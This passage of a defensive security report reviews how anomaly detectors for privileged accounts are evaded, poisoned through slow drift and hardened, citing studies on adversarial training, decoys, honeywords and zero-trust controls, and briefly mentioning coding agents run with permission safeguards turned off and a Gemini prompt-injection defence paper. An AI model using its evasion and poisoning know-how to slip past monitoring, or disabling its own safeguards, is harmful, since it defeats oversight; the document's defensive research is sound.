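The analysis classifies 94.1% of these alerts as harmless noise (roughly 68,700 alerts), 5.8% as security risks (about 4,200) and 0.02% as real attacks (about 15). A risk here means an exposure that nobody has yet exploited, such as a coding agent that runs with its permission safeguards turned off.

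Coding agents cause most of the alerts because their ordinary work resembles the start of an intrusion. They open command shells, read stored credentials, create network tunnels and download software. According to The Hacker News, detection software can't distinguish this work from an intrusion. That may be too strong for a detector that also has data on the agent's current task, but it is plausible for one that records only the agent's actions.

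Employees who connect AI applications to their company accounts, or paste documents into those applications, rarely trigger alerts on their computers, even though data may leave the company this way. The number of alerts is therefore a poor guide to where exposure is greatest.

A team that ignored alerts from AI tools would avoid about 68,700 pointless investigations but miss the 4,200 risks and 15 attacks. An exception for coding agents would especially help an intruder who had taken over a developer's privileged account, since the intruder could open the same shells and read the same credentials as the agent. If investigators had already mistaken such an intruder for a coding agent, the analysis would have counted the alert as noise.

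## Trials of adversarial testing and retraining

Neither reports of real intrusions nor a detector's own alerts can show how often it misses attacks. *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (Nandan and Brautbar, 2026) describes an industrial case study of a detector for Amazon cloud logs. Analysts reviewed only the events the detector flagged, so the study could not estimate how many attacks it missed. To measure this, a defender has to plant attacks and count how many the detector finds. Testing whether the detector is robust also requires attackers who are trying to defeat it. Most published trials of retraining against such attackers use malware, medical readings or images, and very few use account activity.

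### What the test attacker can do

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common mistakes in each. More than half of the papers did not properly consider attacks on the learning system itself. It recommends defining the attacker precisely, assuming that the attacker adapts to the defence and, where possible, giving the attacker full knowledge of it.

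A precise definition of an attacker using a privileged account covers the attacker's knowledge, access, time and share of the training data. A test might specify a thief who has held one database administrator's password for 30 days, can read that person's email but not the detector's scores, and produces a fifth of the account's sessions. The result applies only to that kind of attacker, so an insider who produces every session needs a separate test.

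The attacks should also change when the detector does. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's paper on protecting Gemini from malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, notes that many academic evaluations use fixed attacks and so underestimate an attacker who studies the defence. This matters especially after retraining, because a detector that now stops the old attacks may have become more robust or may have learned to recognise only those attacks.

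The attacks also have to be feasible. Testers can rule out sessions that no server would record by running each altered session on an isolated copy of the servers instead of editing its log. This also avoids contradictions between log entries, which may have distorted some tests of provenance-based detectors.

Finally, the test attacks should differ from harmless activity only in ways that real attacks would. Arp and colleagues tested an Android malware detector on harmless apps from Google's store and malware from Chinese stores, and it found 96% of the malware. When both came from Google's store, it found 85%. In the first test, one of its most useful clues had been a link to Google's store. Similarly, a detector of account misuse could score well by recognising the red team's laptop if the team always worked from the same one.

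### Replaying the same attack against two baselines

This example uses invented numbers to show how a defender could measure the damage from slow drift. A company trains three copies of its detector on the same verified history, then trains each on another 12 weeks of activity. The first copy learns from ordinary work. The second learns from the same work plus several legitimate projects that increase how much data some administrators read. The third learns from the ordinary work plus a simulated attacker who gradually increases the same administrators' reading by the same amount, but in the databases the attack will target.

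The company then gives each copy the same 200 attack records and 10,000 harmless sessions. The attack records are log entries from sessions that a red team ran earlier on isolated servers, so replaying them runs no commands. The copies don't learn from these records. The company sets each copy's threshold on a separate group of harmless sessions so that the copy flags 0.2% of them. Setting the threshold on the test sessions would be one of the mistakes that Arp and colleagues describe.

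| Copy of the detector | Harmless sessions flagged (of 10,000) | Attack records detected (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| After ordinary work | 20 | 150 |
| After legitimate projects | 20 | 138 |
| After the gradual attack | 20 | 96 |
| After the gradual attack, then hardened, at its default threshold | 60 | 130 |
| After the gradual attack, not hardened, with a lower threshold | 60 | 128 |
| After the gradual attack, then hardened, at the original alert budget | 20 | 100 |

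The gradual attack reduced detection from 75% to 48% at the same alert budget. Legitimate change of the same size led to only 12 fewer detections, so most of the loss came from the direction of the change rather than its size.

Suppose the company now hardens the damaged copy by retraining it and reports that detection has risen from 96 records to 130. The hardened copy also flags three times as many harmless sessions, which means 420 false alerts a week instead of 140 in an organisation with 70,000 privileged sessions a week. Lowering the threshold of the unhardened copy has almost the same effect without retraining. If both copies are limited to the original rate of false alerts, the hardened one detects only four more records.

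Even those four may be due to chance. If the hardened copy found 14 records that the other missed but missed 10 that the other found, they differed on 24. Tossing a fair coin 24 times would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 more than half the time.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) plots the results of a malicious-instruction detector before and after adversarial training, at a range of thresholds. This is the right comparison because it shows what retraining adds.

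A replayed record doesn't adapt, so this test measures only how much the gradual change damaged the baseline. To measure the most harm an intruder could do with the damaged baseline, the red team would have to design a new attack against the damaged copy.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training retrains a model on examples altered to deceive it. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Detector Fits All* on malicious packages from PyPI, the main public collection of Python code. They disguised the packages in ways that kept them working, using an automatic search to choose the combination of disguises that best deceived the detector. The table shows the share of malicious packages detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

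| Detector | Original packages | Disguised packages |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 95.3% | 24.3% |
| After adversarial training | 95.6% | 86.8% |

Montaruli and colleagues describe this as an increase in robustness of up to 2.5 times. The new detection rate is about 3.6 times the old one, so the increase itself is about 2.5 times the old rate. They repeated the search against the retrained detector, which makes the test partly adaptive. However, the search used the same set of disguises as the training, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work against a new kind of disguise.

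The improvement was much smaller on real uploads. Over 80 days, the retrained detector found 246 of 354 malicious packages and the original found 242. Each raised 1,210 false alarms. The retrained detector found six more disguised packages but two fewer undisguised ones.

Even this small gain may be overstated, because Montaruli and colleagues trained ten versions of the detector with different amounts of disguised code and chose the best by its results on those same uploads. The other nine versions all found fewer malicious packages than the original detector, and the one trained on all the disguised code found only 146. A later 37-day period provides a fairer test. By then both detectors had also learned from the earlier uploads. The one trained on disguised code found 180 of 216 malicious packages and raised 781 false alarms, while the original found 167 and raised 786.

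Adversarial training added almost no false alarms, but its gain fell from more than 62 percentage points in the laboratory to six in use. Much of the difference probably arose because real attackers seldom used these disguises. Only about a quarter of the malicious packages that the two detectors found in the first period showed any of them. A company that trains its account detector on elaborate mimicry may see a similarly small benefit if most intruders don't use it.

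Training a detector on a wider range of attacks may help it resist unfamiliar ones. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of Android malware, trained an attacking program that tried many different ways to evade a detector. Detectors trained on these varied attacks resisted an unfamiliar attacker better than those trained on attacks optimised separately for each app.

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports that, in tests on network traffic, adversarial training reduced the average success rate of attacks from 56% to 25%, though results varied widely between attacks. The retrained models also had a new, separate category for altered attacks, so the improvement may not come from the new training examples alone. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.82, but this measure averages performance across classes and doesn't show whether false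 alarms increased.

Retraining on mislabelled examples can also make malware harder to detect. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that correctly labelled adversarial samples made malware harder to hide. When mislabelled samples made up 0.5% of the data, the share of adversarial malware that escaped detection rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The F1 score barely changed, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

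Retraining after a red-team exercise is particularly risky for anomaly detectors, because they may learn to accept the red team's sessions if those sessions stay in the ordinary logs. The security team has to remove those sessions or use a training method that marks them as attacks.

### Training on artificial anomalies

An anomaly detector often has no recorded attacks to alter for retraining. Outlier exposure instead adds artificial anomalies to the detector's training data. Facade uses mismatched pairs of employees and documents for a similar purpose.

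*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) describes COBRA, a detector of unusual images, such as photographs of faulty products, that combines artificial anomalies with adversarial training. COBRA distorts normal images, for instance by blurring them or rearranging their parts, and keeps only those that no longer look normal. It then learns to distinguish these from normal images even when an attacker changes every pixel slightly.

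The study measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly receives a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal image. Guessing gives 50%. Across ten datasets, COBRA scored 84.1% on unaltered images and 65.8% under a strong attack by someone with full knowledge of the detector. The best earlier method scored 39.7% under the same attack. On a collection of industrial photographs, COBRA scored 75.1% under attack, but 10.8% without the artificial anomalies.

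Adversarial training worsened COBRA's performance on unaltered images. When Mirzaei and colleagues left it out, the average score on those images rose to 90.7%. The training increased the average share of normal images ranked as more anomalous than an anomaly from 9.3% to 15.9%. The researchers consider such a loss worthwhile where robustness is vital. For privileged accounts, where attacks are rare and false alarms already fill the queue, the same trade-off could leave analysts worse off.

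COBRA's numbers also don't apply directly to account monitoring, because a thief can't change log entries as freely as COBRA's attacker could change pixels. COBRA's attacker could also alter normal images to make them look suspicious, but a thief usually can't do the same to other people's harmless sessions.

In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) used medical data to study anomaly detectors that check patients' readings before a model uses them to predict blood glucose, sepsis or death. An attacker might falsify a glucose reading so that the system recommends too much insulin. ROAST first simulates attacks on every patient and measures their effects. It then trains the detector only on the patients whom the attacks affect least, using both their harmless readings and altered versions of those readings.

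Compared with training on everyone's harmless data, ROAST raised recall by an average of 16.2% against attackers with limited knowledge of the prediction model and 3.9% against attackers with full knowledge. These are relative increases, not percentage points. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 12 diabetes patients, found increases of up to 27.5%.

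ROAST largely preserved precision, the share of alerts that are real. A serious exception was a detector that compares each reading with its nearest neighbours, whose precision fell from 60% to 39% in the test with the better-informed attackers. At that level, analysts see between four and five false alarms for every three real alerts, up from two.

The comparison also doesn't hold the false positive rate constant. Four of the five detectors used a setting that treats about half of the training data as unusual. That setting suits ROAST, because half of its training data was altered readings, but the ordinary detectors trained only on harmless readings. Some of the difference in recall could therefore come from the thresholds, as in the invented example.

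None of the attackers knew about the anomaly detector or tried to lower its score. Even so, selecting patients for training didn't always help. Against one of the stronger attacks, ROAST had a recall of 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 of a detector trained on all patients with artificial anomalies.

ROAST's approach, applied to accounts, might mean training mostly on those with regular activity, such as backup accounts. Administrators with irregular but legitimate work could then trigger more alerts. Elnawawy and colleagues similarly attribute some of the nearest-neighbour detector's extra false alarms to patients left out of training.

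### Ensembles and certified bounds

An ensemble combines several detectors so that an attacker has to deceive more than one of them. The idea goes back to at least 2006, when Perdisci, Gu and Lee published a paper on hardening a network anomaly detector with several one-class models, cited in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (2018). In Kravchik and colleagues' test on artificial signals, two detectors together were much harder to poison than either one alone.

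The drawback of combining detectors depends on how they vote. If either of two detectors can raise an alert, their false alarms add up, as with Elastic's nine Windows jobs. Keeping the total down requires raising both thresholds, which misses some attacks. Requiring detectors to agree reduces false alarms but makes evasion easier. ProvFusion's voting rule keeps false alarms down, for example, but an attacker can prevent an alert by deceiving only four of its seven detectors.

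A certified bound is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a detector's verdict. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) pursues such guarantees for malware and cites several ways to obtain them, including methods that judge parts of a file separately and take a majority vote. Suppose a detector did the same with a session, dividing it into 20 blocks, and 15 of them looked suspicious. An attacker who could alter only four blocks would leave at least 11 suspicious ones, so the verdict would stand, but one who could alter five could force a tie.

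For a privileged account, a limit on how much the attacker can change is hard to justify, because an intruder may generate all the activity in a session. The limit is easier to justify if some of the evidence comes from other systems, such as the password vault or the personnel records.

Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and uses the most common result. It guarantees that any alteration smaller than a calculated distance will not change that result. This could suit a feature such as the number of records read, but it is hard to define the distance between an ordinary session and one that grants somebody administrator rights.

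A certificate doesn't limit false alarms. It guarantees that changes to the input within a set limit won't alter the verdict, even if that verdict wrongly flags an honest administrator. Judging small blocks or noisy copies of a session also gives the detector less information, so it will probably make more mistakes on ordinary sessions.

### Trials on account behaviour

*Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning Cyber Defenses Using Log Data* (Steverson, Mullin and Ahiskali, 2020) reports the published trial that comes closest to testing a privileged-account detector. The trial used a neural network trained on one day of real authentication logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The network predicted each part of a log line from the parts before it, and lines it predicted badly received high anomaly scores.

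The researchers tried to harden the network with dropout, which switches off a random fraction of its units during training so that it can't depend on only a few of them. The effect is similar to combining many smaller networks. They trained six versions, with dropout rates from 0% to 90%, and attacked each with a program that wrote artificial log lines and learned from the resulting scores.

In five of the six versions, the artificial lines eventually scored about as low as real ones, or lower. Only the version with 90% dropout clearly resisted, but it was worse at finding real red-team activity, with an AUROC of 0.933 compared with 0.991 without dropout. On a day with six million log lines, the average red-team line would rank below about 400,000 harmless lines instead of 54,000. Dropout of 70% lowered the AUROC only to 0.987, but gave far less protection.

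The attacker in this trial had an unrealistic advantage. The program trained for 100,000 steps and, at each step, requested 50 scores from the detector for each part of a line. If each of a line's nine fields counts as one part, it requested about 45 million scores in total. A thief without a copy of the detector could not make that many test logins and would not see the scores.

In another respect, the attack was too easy, because the artificial lines only had to look ordinary. They did not have to involve a particular user or achieve anything. The trial therefore shows that a program can learn what this detector classifies as normal, but not that a useful attack could be carried out using only activity it classifies that way.

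*Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning* (Dey, Velay and colleagues, 2020) describes tests for a behaviour-analytics system at Airbus. In one scenario, an AI attacker tries to avoid a detector that has stopped learning, and in the other, it tries to gradually corrupt the baseline of a detector that is still learning. Running both helps to separate evasion from poisoning. The AI attacker was unfinished and automated only parts of two of the seven phases of an attack, so the paper is more useful as a design than as evidence of robustness.

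The paper's main defence against slow drift is feedback from analysts, who sort alerts into attacks, false alarms and behaviour that is dangerous but authorised, such as administrators' work. The system keeps a separate list of this authorised behaviour, which avoids teaching the detector that dangerous actions are harmless in general. But if the list doesn't record who may perform an action and when, an intruder could use the same permission.

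*Improving behavior based authentication against adversarial attack using XAI* (2024) tested a system that recognises users by how they move the mouse. Examining more movements made the system more accurate without an attack, but the version that used all ten became much worse under attack. A version that selected only two did better, particularly when the attacker had altered a movement it ignored.

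*An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (2025) applies a similar idea to malware. Its detector focuses on critical groups of actions and filters out the harmless-looking ones that an attacker inserts. It resisted inserted actions better than the other models in the comparison. An attacker who knew which actions a detector ignored or filtered out could change tactics, so both ideas still need to be tested against attackers who adapt to the defence.

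No published trial appears to have compared a hardened detector of privileged-account misuse with the original version against an adaptive attacker at a fixed false positive rate.

### Attacking the drift alarm as well

Many organisations could add a drift detector as a second defence alongside their main model. In August 2026, Yang and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested this arrangement with Windows and Android malware. A classifier labelled each program harmless or malicious, and a drift detector sent the 500 least familiar programs to a human analyst. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware harmless and the drift detector did not send it to the analyst. The attacker knew 10% of the original training data and practised on substitute models.

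Larger alterations worked better against the classifier alone. On the Windows data, the success rate rose from about 78% with the smallest alterations to 100% with the largest. But when a drift detector called CADE was also in place, large alterations could make the malware look harmless to the classifier yet unlike anything in the training data, so CADE sent it to the analyst.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker added harmless programs with a hidden pattern to the training data so that malware with the same pattern would later go undetected. Beyond a certain point, adding more of these programs reduced the attack's success, because the drift detector's network had to tell the similar programs apart. It ran out of room near the centre of the harmless group and learned to place them farther away.

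This protection depended on the design. Transcendent, a different drift detector, measures how far a program is from the boundary between harmless and malicious. It can therefore rate a program far on the harmless side as typical even if the program resembles nothing in the training data. The attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used a network trained only to classify programs.

These results support using a drift alarm against clumsy attacks, but less so against slow drift, because a patient intruder already avoids large changes. The amount of human review was also generous, since 500 programs made up 8% of the Windows test data and 12% of the Android data. Reviewing 8% of 70,000 weekly privileged sessions would mean examining 5,600 a week.

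Drift detectors that compare two periods also have predictable blind spots, as Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) prove in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*. If a detector compares the past seven days with the seven before, any pattern that repeats every seven days looks the same in both periods, however much activity varies within the week. If an intruder starts copying a database every Saturday, the detector can detect the change only until both periods contain a copy.

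Combined detectors miss only the changes that every one of them misses. If a second detector compares ten-day periods, only patterns that repeat every day escape both. In 500 simulated runs of each test, the results matched the theory in all but one case.

The same property can reduce false alarms. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network. Their detector raised alarms about weekends when it compared one-day periods, but with one-week periods it mainly found the leak. A company could match its comparison periods to administrators' maintenance schedule, but an intruder who followed that schedule would also set off fewer alarms.

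The proof assumes unlimited data, and when an account produces few records, ordinary variation can hide slow drift. Suppose an administrator's daily reading varies by about 20% and an intruder adds 5% a week. The intruder would raise the weekly average by about 5% from one week to the next, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 11%. Comparing the current week with a clean week from months earlier would reveal the change, as would a trusted older copy of the detector.

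Attackers can also trigger a drift detector deliberately. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) warns that they may learn how the detector behaves and manipulate it. According to *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020), attackers can create false drift in a stable period to force an unnecessary update, or interfere with a model's adaptation to real change.

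A drift alarm should not start retraining automatically, because an intruder could then choose when the detector is retrained and supply some of the training data. Having the alarm pause updates until someone has checked the new activity is safer, but an intruder could exploit that rule too, by triggering enough alarms to keep the baseline out of date.

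## Safeguards outside the detector

When an intruder deceives a detector, the damage depends on what the stolen account can do. Other controls can limit that damage without relying on the account's learned baseline. They are worth having because many defences for machine-learning models have worked in tests but come with no proof, according to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (2025). NIST suggests that organisations which trust models in high-stakes settings may need measures beyond adversarial testing, but deliberately does not say how to choose them.

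The table lists seven such measures. The last column separates experimental results from reasoning about how a measure works and from expert advice.

| Safeguard | What it stops | How an attacker can get past it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary privileges | Use of a stolen account between its owner's tasks | Wait for the owner's next task | Reasoning |
| Second-person approval | Harm by one insider or through one stolen account | Give a plausible reason | Reasoning |
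| Fixed rules | Attacks that need a forbidden action, however slowly they develop | Stay within the rules | Reasoning |
| Protected logs | Changes to past entries | Forge entries before they leave the machine | Advice |
| Decoys | Exploration of unfamiliar systems and data | Touch only what the account already uses | Experiments, mostly with fake computers |
| Human review of baseline changes | Unnoticed slow drift | Make the change look like a new project | Advice |
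| Saved older models | Lasting damage from poisoning | Arrive before the oldest saved copy | Advice |

### Privileges that expire

With temporary privileges, the access system grants an administrator rights over a database for one task and then withdraws them, rather than leaving them in place permanently. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) describes how this can work in a network that trusts no request merely because it comes from inside. A central service evaluates each request, a gateway opens a connection to the database, and the service ends the connection when the task is finished or a security alert occurs.

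If the administrator needs three two-hour grants of access a week, a stolen password opens the database for six hours a week instead of 168. At any other time, the thief has to request a new grant, which the administrator may notice.

Temporary privileges should also slow poisoning. Suppose an attacker adds 18 sessions a week to an account that otherwise has two. The attacker's share of the sessions is then 90%, and Kloft and Laskov's limit on the expected shift is nine radii. If the attacker can work only during the owner's grants, and fits in one session for each of the owner's, the share falls to 50% and the limit to one radius.

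An insider with a genuine task is granted the same access as anyone else, and a thief who controls the administrator's computer can wait until access is granted. NIST acknowledges that someone with valid credentials and a company device may still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach. Issuing a new credential for each task can also worsen the detector's cold start problem.

### A second person's approval

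If a privileged action requires a colleague's approval, an attacker needs more than one stolen account to carry it out. The requirement also stops an insider acting alone, provided that the colleague examines the request.

Careful checking by a colleague is hard to sustain if every request needs approval. Suppose 20 administrators each make three requests a day, and each request takes two minutes to check. That is two hours of checking a day and 15,000 decisions in a year of 250 working days. If two of those requests are malicious, a colleague who approves everything will be right 99.99% of the time but stop neither attack. If only rare, destructive actions such as deleting backups need approval, the approver has time to telephone the person and ask why.

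Approvers may also trust a cautious insider too easily, as colleagues did in Ferrel's simulation. A ticket explaining the task gives the approver something to check, but the insider may be able to write the ticket too.

### Rules that do not learn

An intruder can't shift a fixed rule by changing behaviour gradually. NIST gives the example of a personnel employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day and triggers an alert by suddenly opening more than 100. Suppose an intruder starts at 30 a day and raises that number by 5% each week. A baseline that keeps updating might never flag the increase, and the intruder would pass 100 after about 25 weeks. A fixed limit of 100 would raise an alert at that point.

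An intruder who knows the daily limit can open 99 records every working day, or almost 25,000 a year. A second limit of 1,000 a month would reduce this to 12,000 a year and still let the employee open almost twice as many records as usual each month. Fixed rules therefore limit how many records an intruder can steal slowly, but they may not reveal the theft.

Fixed rules also prevent ordinary-looking evidence from outweighing a dangerous action. NIST distinguishes systems that require a request to meet every condition from those that calculate a weighted score. Pandey and colleagues' cloud detector uses a weighted score and gives little weight to the sensitivity of a resource. A rule requiring approval to switch off the audit log applies even if the request comes from the usual device at the usual hour.

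NIST says an access system should ideally consider an account's history, and that doing so can help against an attacker who stays close to "normal" requests. Its examples are a sudden jump in records requested and logins at unusual times, which a patient intruder would avoid. The experiments on mimicry and poisoning give reason to doubt that history alone would catch such an intruder. NIST expects determined attackers to change their behaviour, and lists how they will do so as an open question.

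NIST suggests that a new access system may first run in a mode that allows most requests, so that administrators can compare real activity with the draft policy. If an intruder is already present, administrators could mistake the intruder's activity for a business need and allow it in the final policy. Anyone who can edit the policy can also weaken it later, so NIST calls for the organisation to log and audit every change.

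### Logs the account holder cannot alter

A protected log sends each entry to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. It can also chain the entries together with hashes, short codes computed from data. If H is the hash function, the code for entry i is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Changing an old log entry changes its code and every code after it. The log's latest code will then no longer match a copy kept where the administrator can't reach it.

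Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, a guide from the developers of an open-source intrusion detection system, recommends hashing, append-only logs and forward-secure logging, which prevents someone who takes over a machine from forging entries logged before the takeover. These measures stop an intruder from erasing evidence or rewriting the history that a detector will learn from, but an administrator who controls a server can still suppress an entry before it leaves the server. A second source can sometimes reveal the omission, for instance if the network recorded a large transfer that is missing from the server's log.

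Organisations also need to control who can read the logs. Goyal and colleagues' simulated intruders used audit logs to learn which activity to imitate. NIST warns that attackers could use stored monitoring data and access policies to identify the most valuable accounts, and recommends allowing access to this information only from designated administrator accounts. This leaves fewer people able to plan a mimicry attack from the logs, but it doesn't stop those administrators from doing so.

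### Decoys tested on professional intruders

A decoy is a fake computer, password or record that nobody needs for legitimate work. Using one is suspicious whatever the account's baseline, so an attacker can't hide it by poisoning the detector. Decoys may expose an intruder who has to explore, but not one who does only what the account's owner does.

The largest controlled test is *The Tularosa Study*, which recruited more than 130 professional penetration testers, people organisations pay to attack their systems. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results of 123 of them. Each spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated network with 50 real computers. For about half the testers, the network also had 50 decoys, which answered scans much like real computers, but every attack on them failed.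 The researchers told some testers in each group that the network might contain deception.

| Measure | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Minutes until first decoy alert, average | – | – | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| Testers who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

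(The paper also gives a combined average of 1.4 exploits for the two decoy groups, which can't be right if their separate averages are 2.3 and 1.9.)

Every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real computer. Half the computers were decoys, and 52% of the commands that contained a network address named a decoy, which is about what random choice would produce. The decoys seem to have worked by doubling the number of targets, so a company that adds five decoys to 500 servers shouldn't expect the same result.

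In the finding closest to privileged accounts, testers who broke into a real computer could discover an administrator account. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) reports that 53% of testers with neither decoys nor a warning tried to use it, compared with 25% of those with both. (The 2021 paper prints a p-value of 0.0034 for this difference, but its test statistic implies about 0.034.) The decoys probably helped by keeping testers from reaching the account, a stage that a thief who starts with an administrator's password has already passed.

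Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may work better when attackers know about them. Warned testers set off more alerts in total than unwarned ones, and some said they had wasted time hunting for the deception. But only half as many warned testers tried to log in to a decoy. Warning intruders could therefore make decoy passwords less effective, because a decoy password raises an alert only when someone uses it, while a decoy computer can raise one when someone scans it. The experiment didn't test decoy passwords. Without decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect.

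The testers had little reason to be careful, because nobody was defending the network and being noticed had no consequences. They each set off more than 12,000 decoy alerts on average, mostly by scanning. A thief trying to pass as an administrator would probably scan much less. The testers also had only a day, while more than half said their usual assignments lasted a week or longer.

In an earlier pilot, a team of three attacked a working research network in four phases. In the first phase, when they didn't know about the decoys, they aimed 83% of their attacks at decoys, which made up only 19% of the machines. By the last phase, they had read the decoy product's manual and avoided detection, but only by using slower methods and sending no packets of their own. An administrator who installed the decoys would start with the same knowledge, so somebody else should place them.

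Ferguson-Walter reports that in the Moonraker study, deception on the target computers reduced the number of participants who completed the task and slowed those who did. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes three rounds of two-day attacks, with 19, 20 and 22 participants. It tests features meant to trigger errors of judgement, and does not test decoy credentials. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) found that, in simulations with automated attackers, decoys sharply reduced the number of attacks that gained privileged access but often increased the number that gained ordinary access.

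### Fake records and passwords

Fake records are better suited to catching an insider who already has access to the database. *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, describes an experiment by Shabtai and colleagues in which students played bankers approving loans. The students could earn a larger commission by misusing the data to send customers to a private lender. When 20% of the listed applications were fake, the experimenters detected every loan that students referred to that lender.

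The number of fake records needed depends on how many records a thief takes. If a fraction f of the records are fake and the thief takes k at random, the chance of avoiding every fake is (1 − f)ᵏ. That chance is about 11% when 20% of the records are fake and the thief takes ten. If only one record in 1,000 is fake, a thief who copies 5,000 records has less than a 1% chance of avoiding every fake, but one who wants a single customer's file will almost certainly avoid them.

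A backup account that copies the whole database each night reads every fake record, so the company has to exempt it from the alert for reading those records. An intruder who takes over the account inherits the exemption. The fake records may still reveal the theft later if someone tries to contact one of the fictitious customers.

Decoy passwords called honeywords protect against theft of the password database itself. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) explains that the system stores several decoys alongside each real password, while a separate service records which one is real. If someone logs in with a decoy, the service raises an alert. This can catch a single misuse, which behavioural monitoring may miss, but it does not help if the thief obtained the real password from the administrator.

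Honeywords work poorly with passwords that people choose themselves. Many people reuse their passwords, so a thief can try the candidates on other sites to see which one works. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) found that, for such passwords, no known method of generating honeywords strikes a good balance between missed breaches and false alarms. A vault that creates a random password for each privileged account should largely avoid the problem, because the real password looks no more plausible than the decoys and works nowhere else.

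Defenders can also plant complete fake credentials, such as cloud access keys, where an intruder might look for real ones. *PHANTOM* (2026) compared fakes made from templates with fakes adapted to an organisation's own names and conventions. Three models of automated scanners would flag 39.1% of the template fakes as decoys but only 13% of the adapted ones. A human intruder who has read the organisation's mail might spot more of the fakes than the scanners would.

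The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has tested deception products with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers. It warned that badly configured tools may miss threats and create a false sense of security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. About 90% of the organisations preferred not to reveal that they used deception. The Tularosa results suggest that this secrecy may reduce the benefit of decoy computers, though it makes more sense for decoy passwords.

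### Reviewing changes and going back

Abstractions Lab recommends freezing a detector's updates when the baseline drifts unusually and requiring an analyst to approve significant changes, such as a change of more than 20% in an important feature. A system that compares each week only with the previous one would miss an intruder who increases an account's reading by 5% a week. If it instead compares each week with the baseline an analyst last approved, it raises an alert after four weeks, when the reading is about 22% above that baseline (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22).

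A tenfold increase would then require about 12 approvals over 48 weeks. Each request would show a rise of only 22%, so an analyst who saw nothing else might approve them all. The pattern would be much clearer if each request also showed the change since the start of the year.

In published tests, researchers often assume that this human step works. Those who tested Facade at Google, for example, assumed that analysts would recognise any attack among the events they examined. Alert overload can make this step fail even if analysts never make a mistake. At 20 minutes per alert, one analyst can examine 24 in an eight-hour day. If an attacker increases the daily queue from ten alerts to 110 and the analyst chooses among them at random, the analyst will investigate only about 20% of attacks, even if the detector flags 90%. Alerts from decoys and fixed rules could go into a separate queue so that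 the extra alerts don't crowd them out.

If a reviewer finds poisoning, the company can restore a model saved before the attack. A company that keeps monthly copies for a year has no clean one if the intruder arrived 14 months ago. The company also has to remove the intruder's records from the training data, or the detector will learn the same behaviour again at the next update. NIST recommends controlling access to training data and verifying its origin and integrity, which would make those records easier to find.

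Restoring an older model also discards legitimate changes that the detector has learned since. Running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks would show where they disagree, but would also produce more alerts. Abstractions Lab advises keeping saved models in read-only storage where possible and giving different people permission to monitor, configure and retrain the detector. Otherwise, an administrator who poisoned the current model could replace the older ones too.

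Official catalogues offer less detail on these measures. MITRE's entry on poisoning a security monitor's training data describes the attack but doesn't yet link it to any digital objects, which MITRE's D3FEND catalogue uses to connect attacks with defences. NIST has published a more practical guide to zero-trust access, with 19 example systems built with 24 collaborators. The examples show that organisations can assemble such systems from commercial products, but they don't measure how many intruders the systems stop.

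### Privacy, delay and emergencies

Recording privileged sessions can capture personal messages, patients' details or anything else on an administrator's screen. NIST advises organisations to identify such privacy risks and suggests informing users, obtaining their consent and training them. It also notes that some people resent feeling constantly monitored. Decoys are much less intrusive because they collect data only about people who interact with them.

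Repeated checks can also cause what NIST describes as security fatigue, in which people face so many security demands that their productivity suffers. NIST reports mixed evidence on how a second authentication factor changes behaviour. Administrators who wait for approval several times a day may ask for longer grants or broader rights than they need, which would undo much of the benefit of temporary privileges.

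Waiting for approval is most dangerous when a critical system has failed, such as when a hospital's database stops at three in the morning and the only approver is asleep. Many organisations keep an emergency account that bypasses approval in such cases. NIST warns that parts of the access system may be unreachable during an outage, and that people may not have their devices or login tokens, so the emergency route shouldn't depend on any of these.

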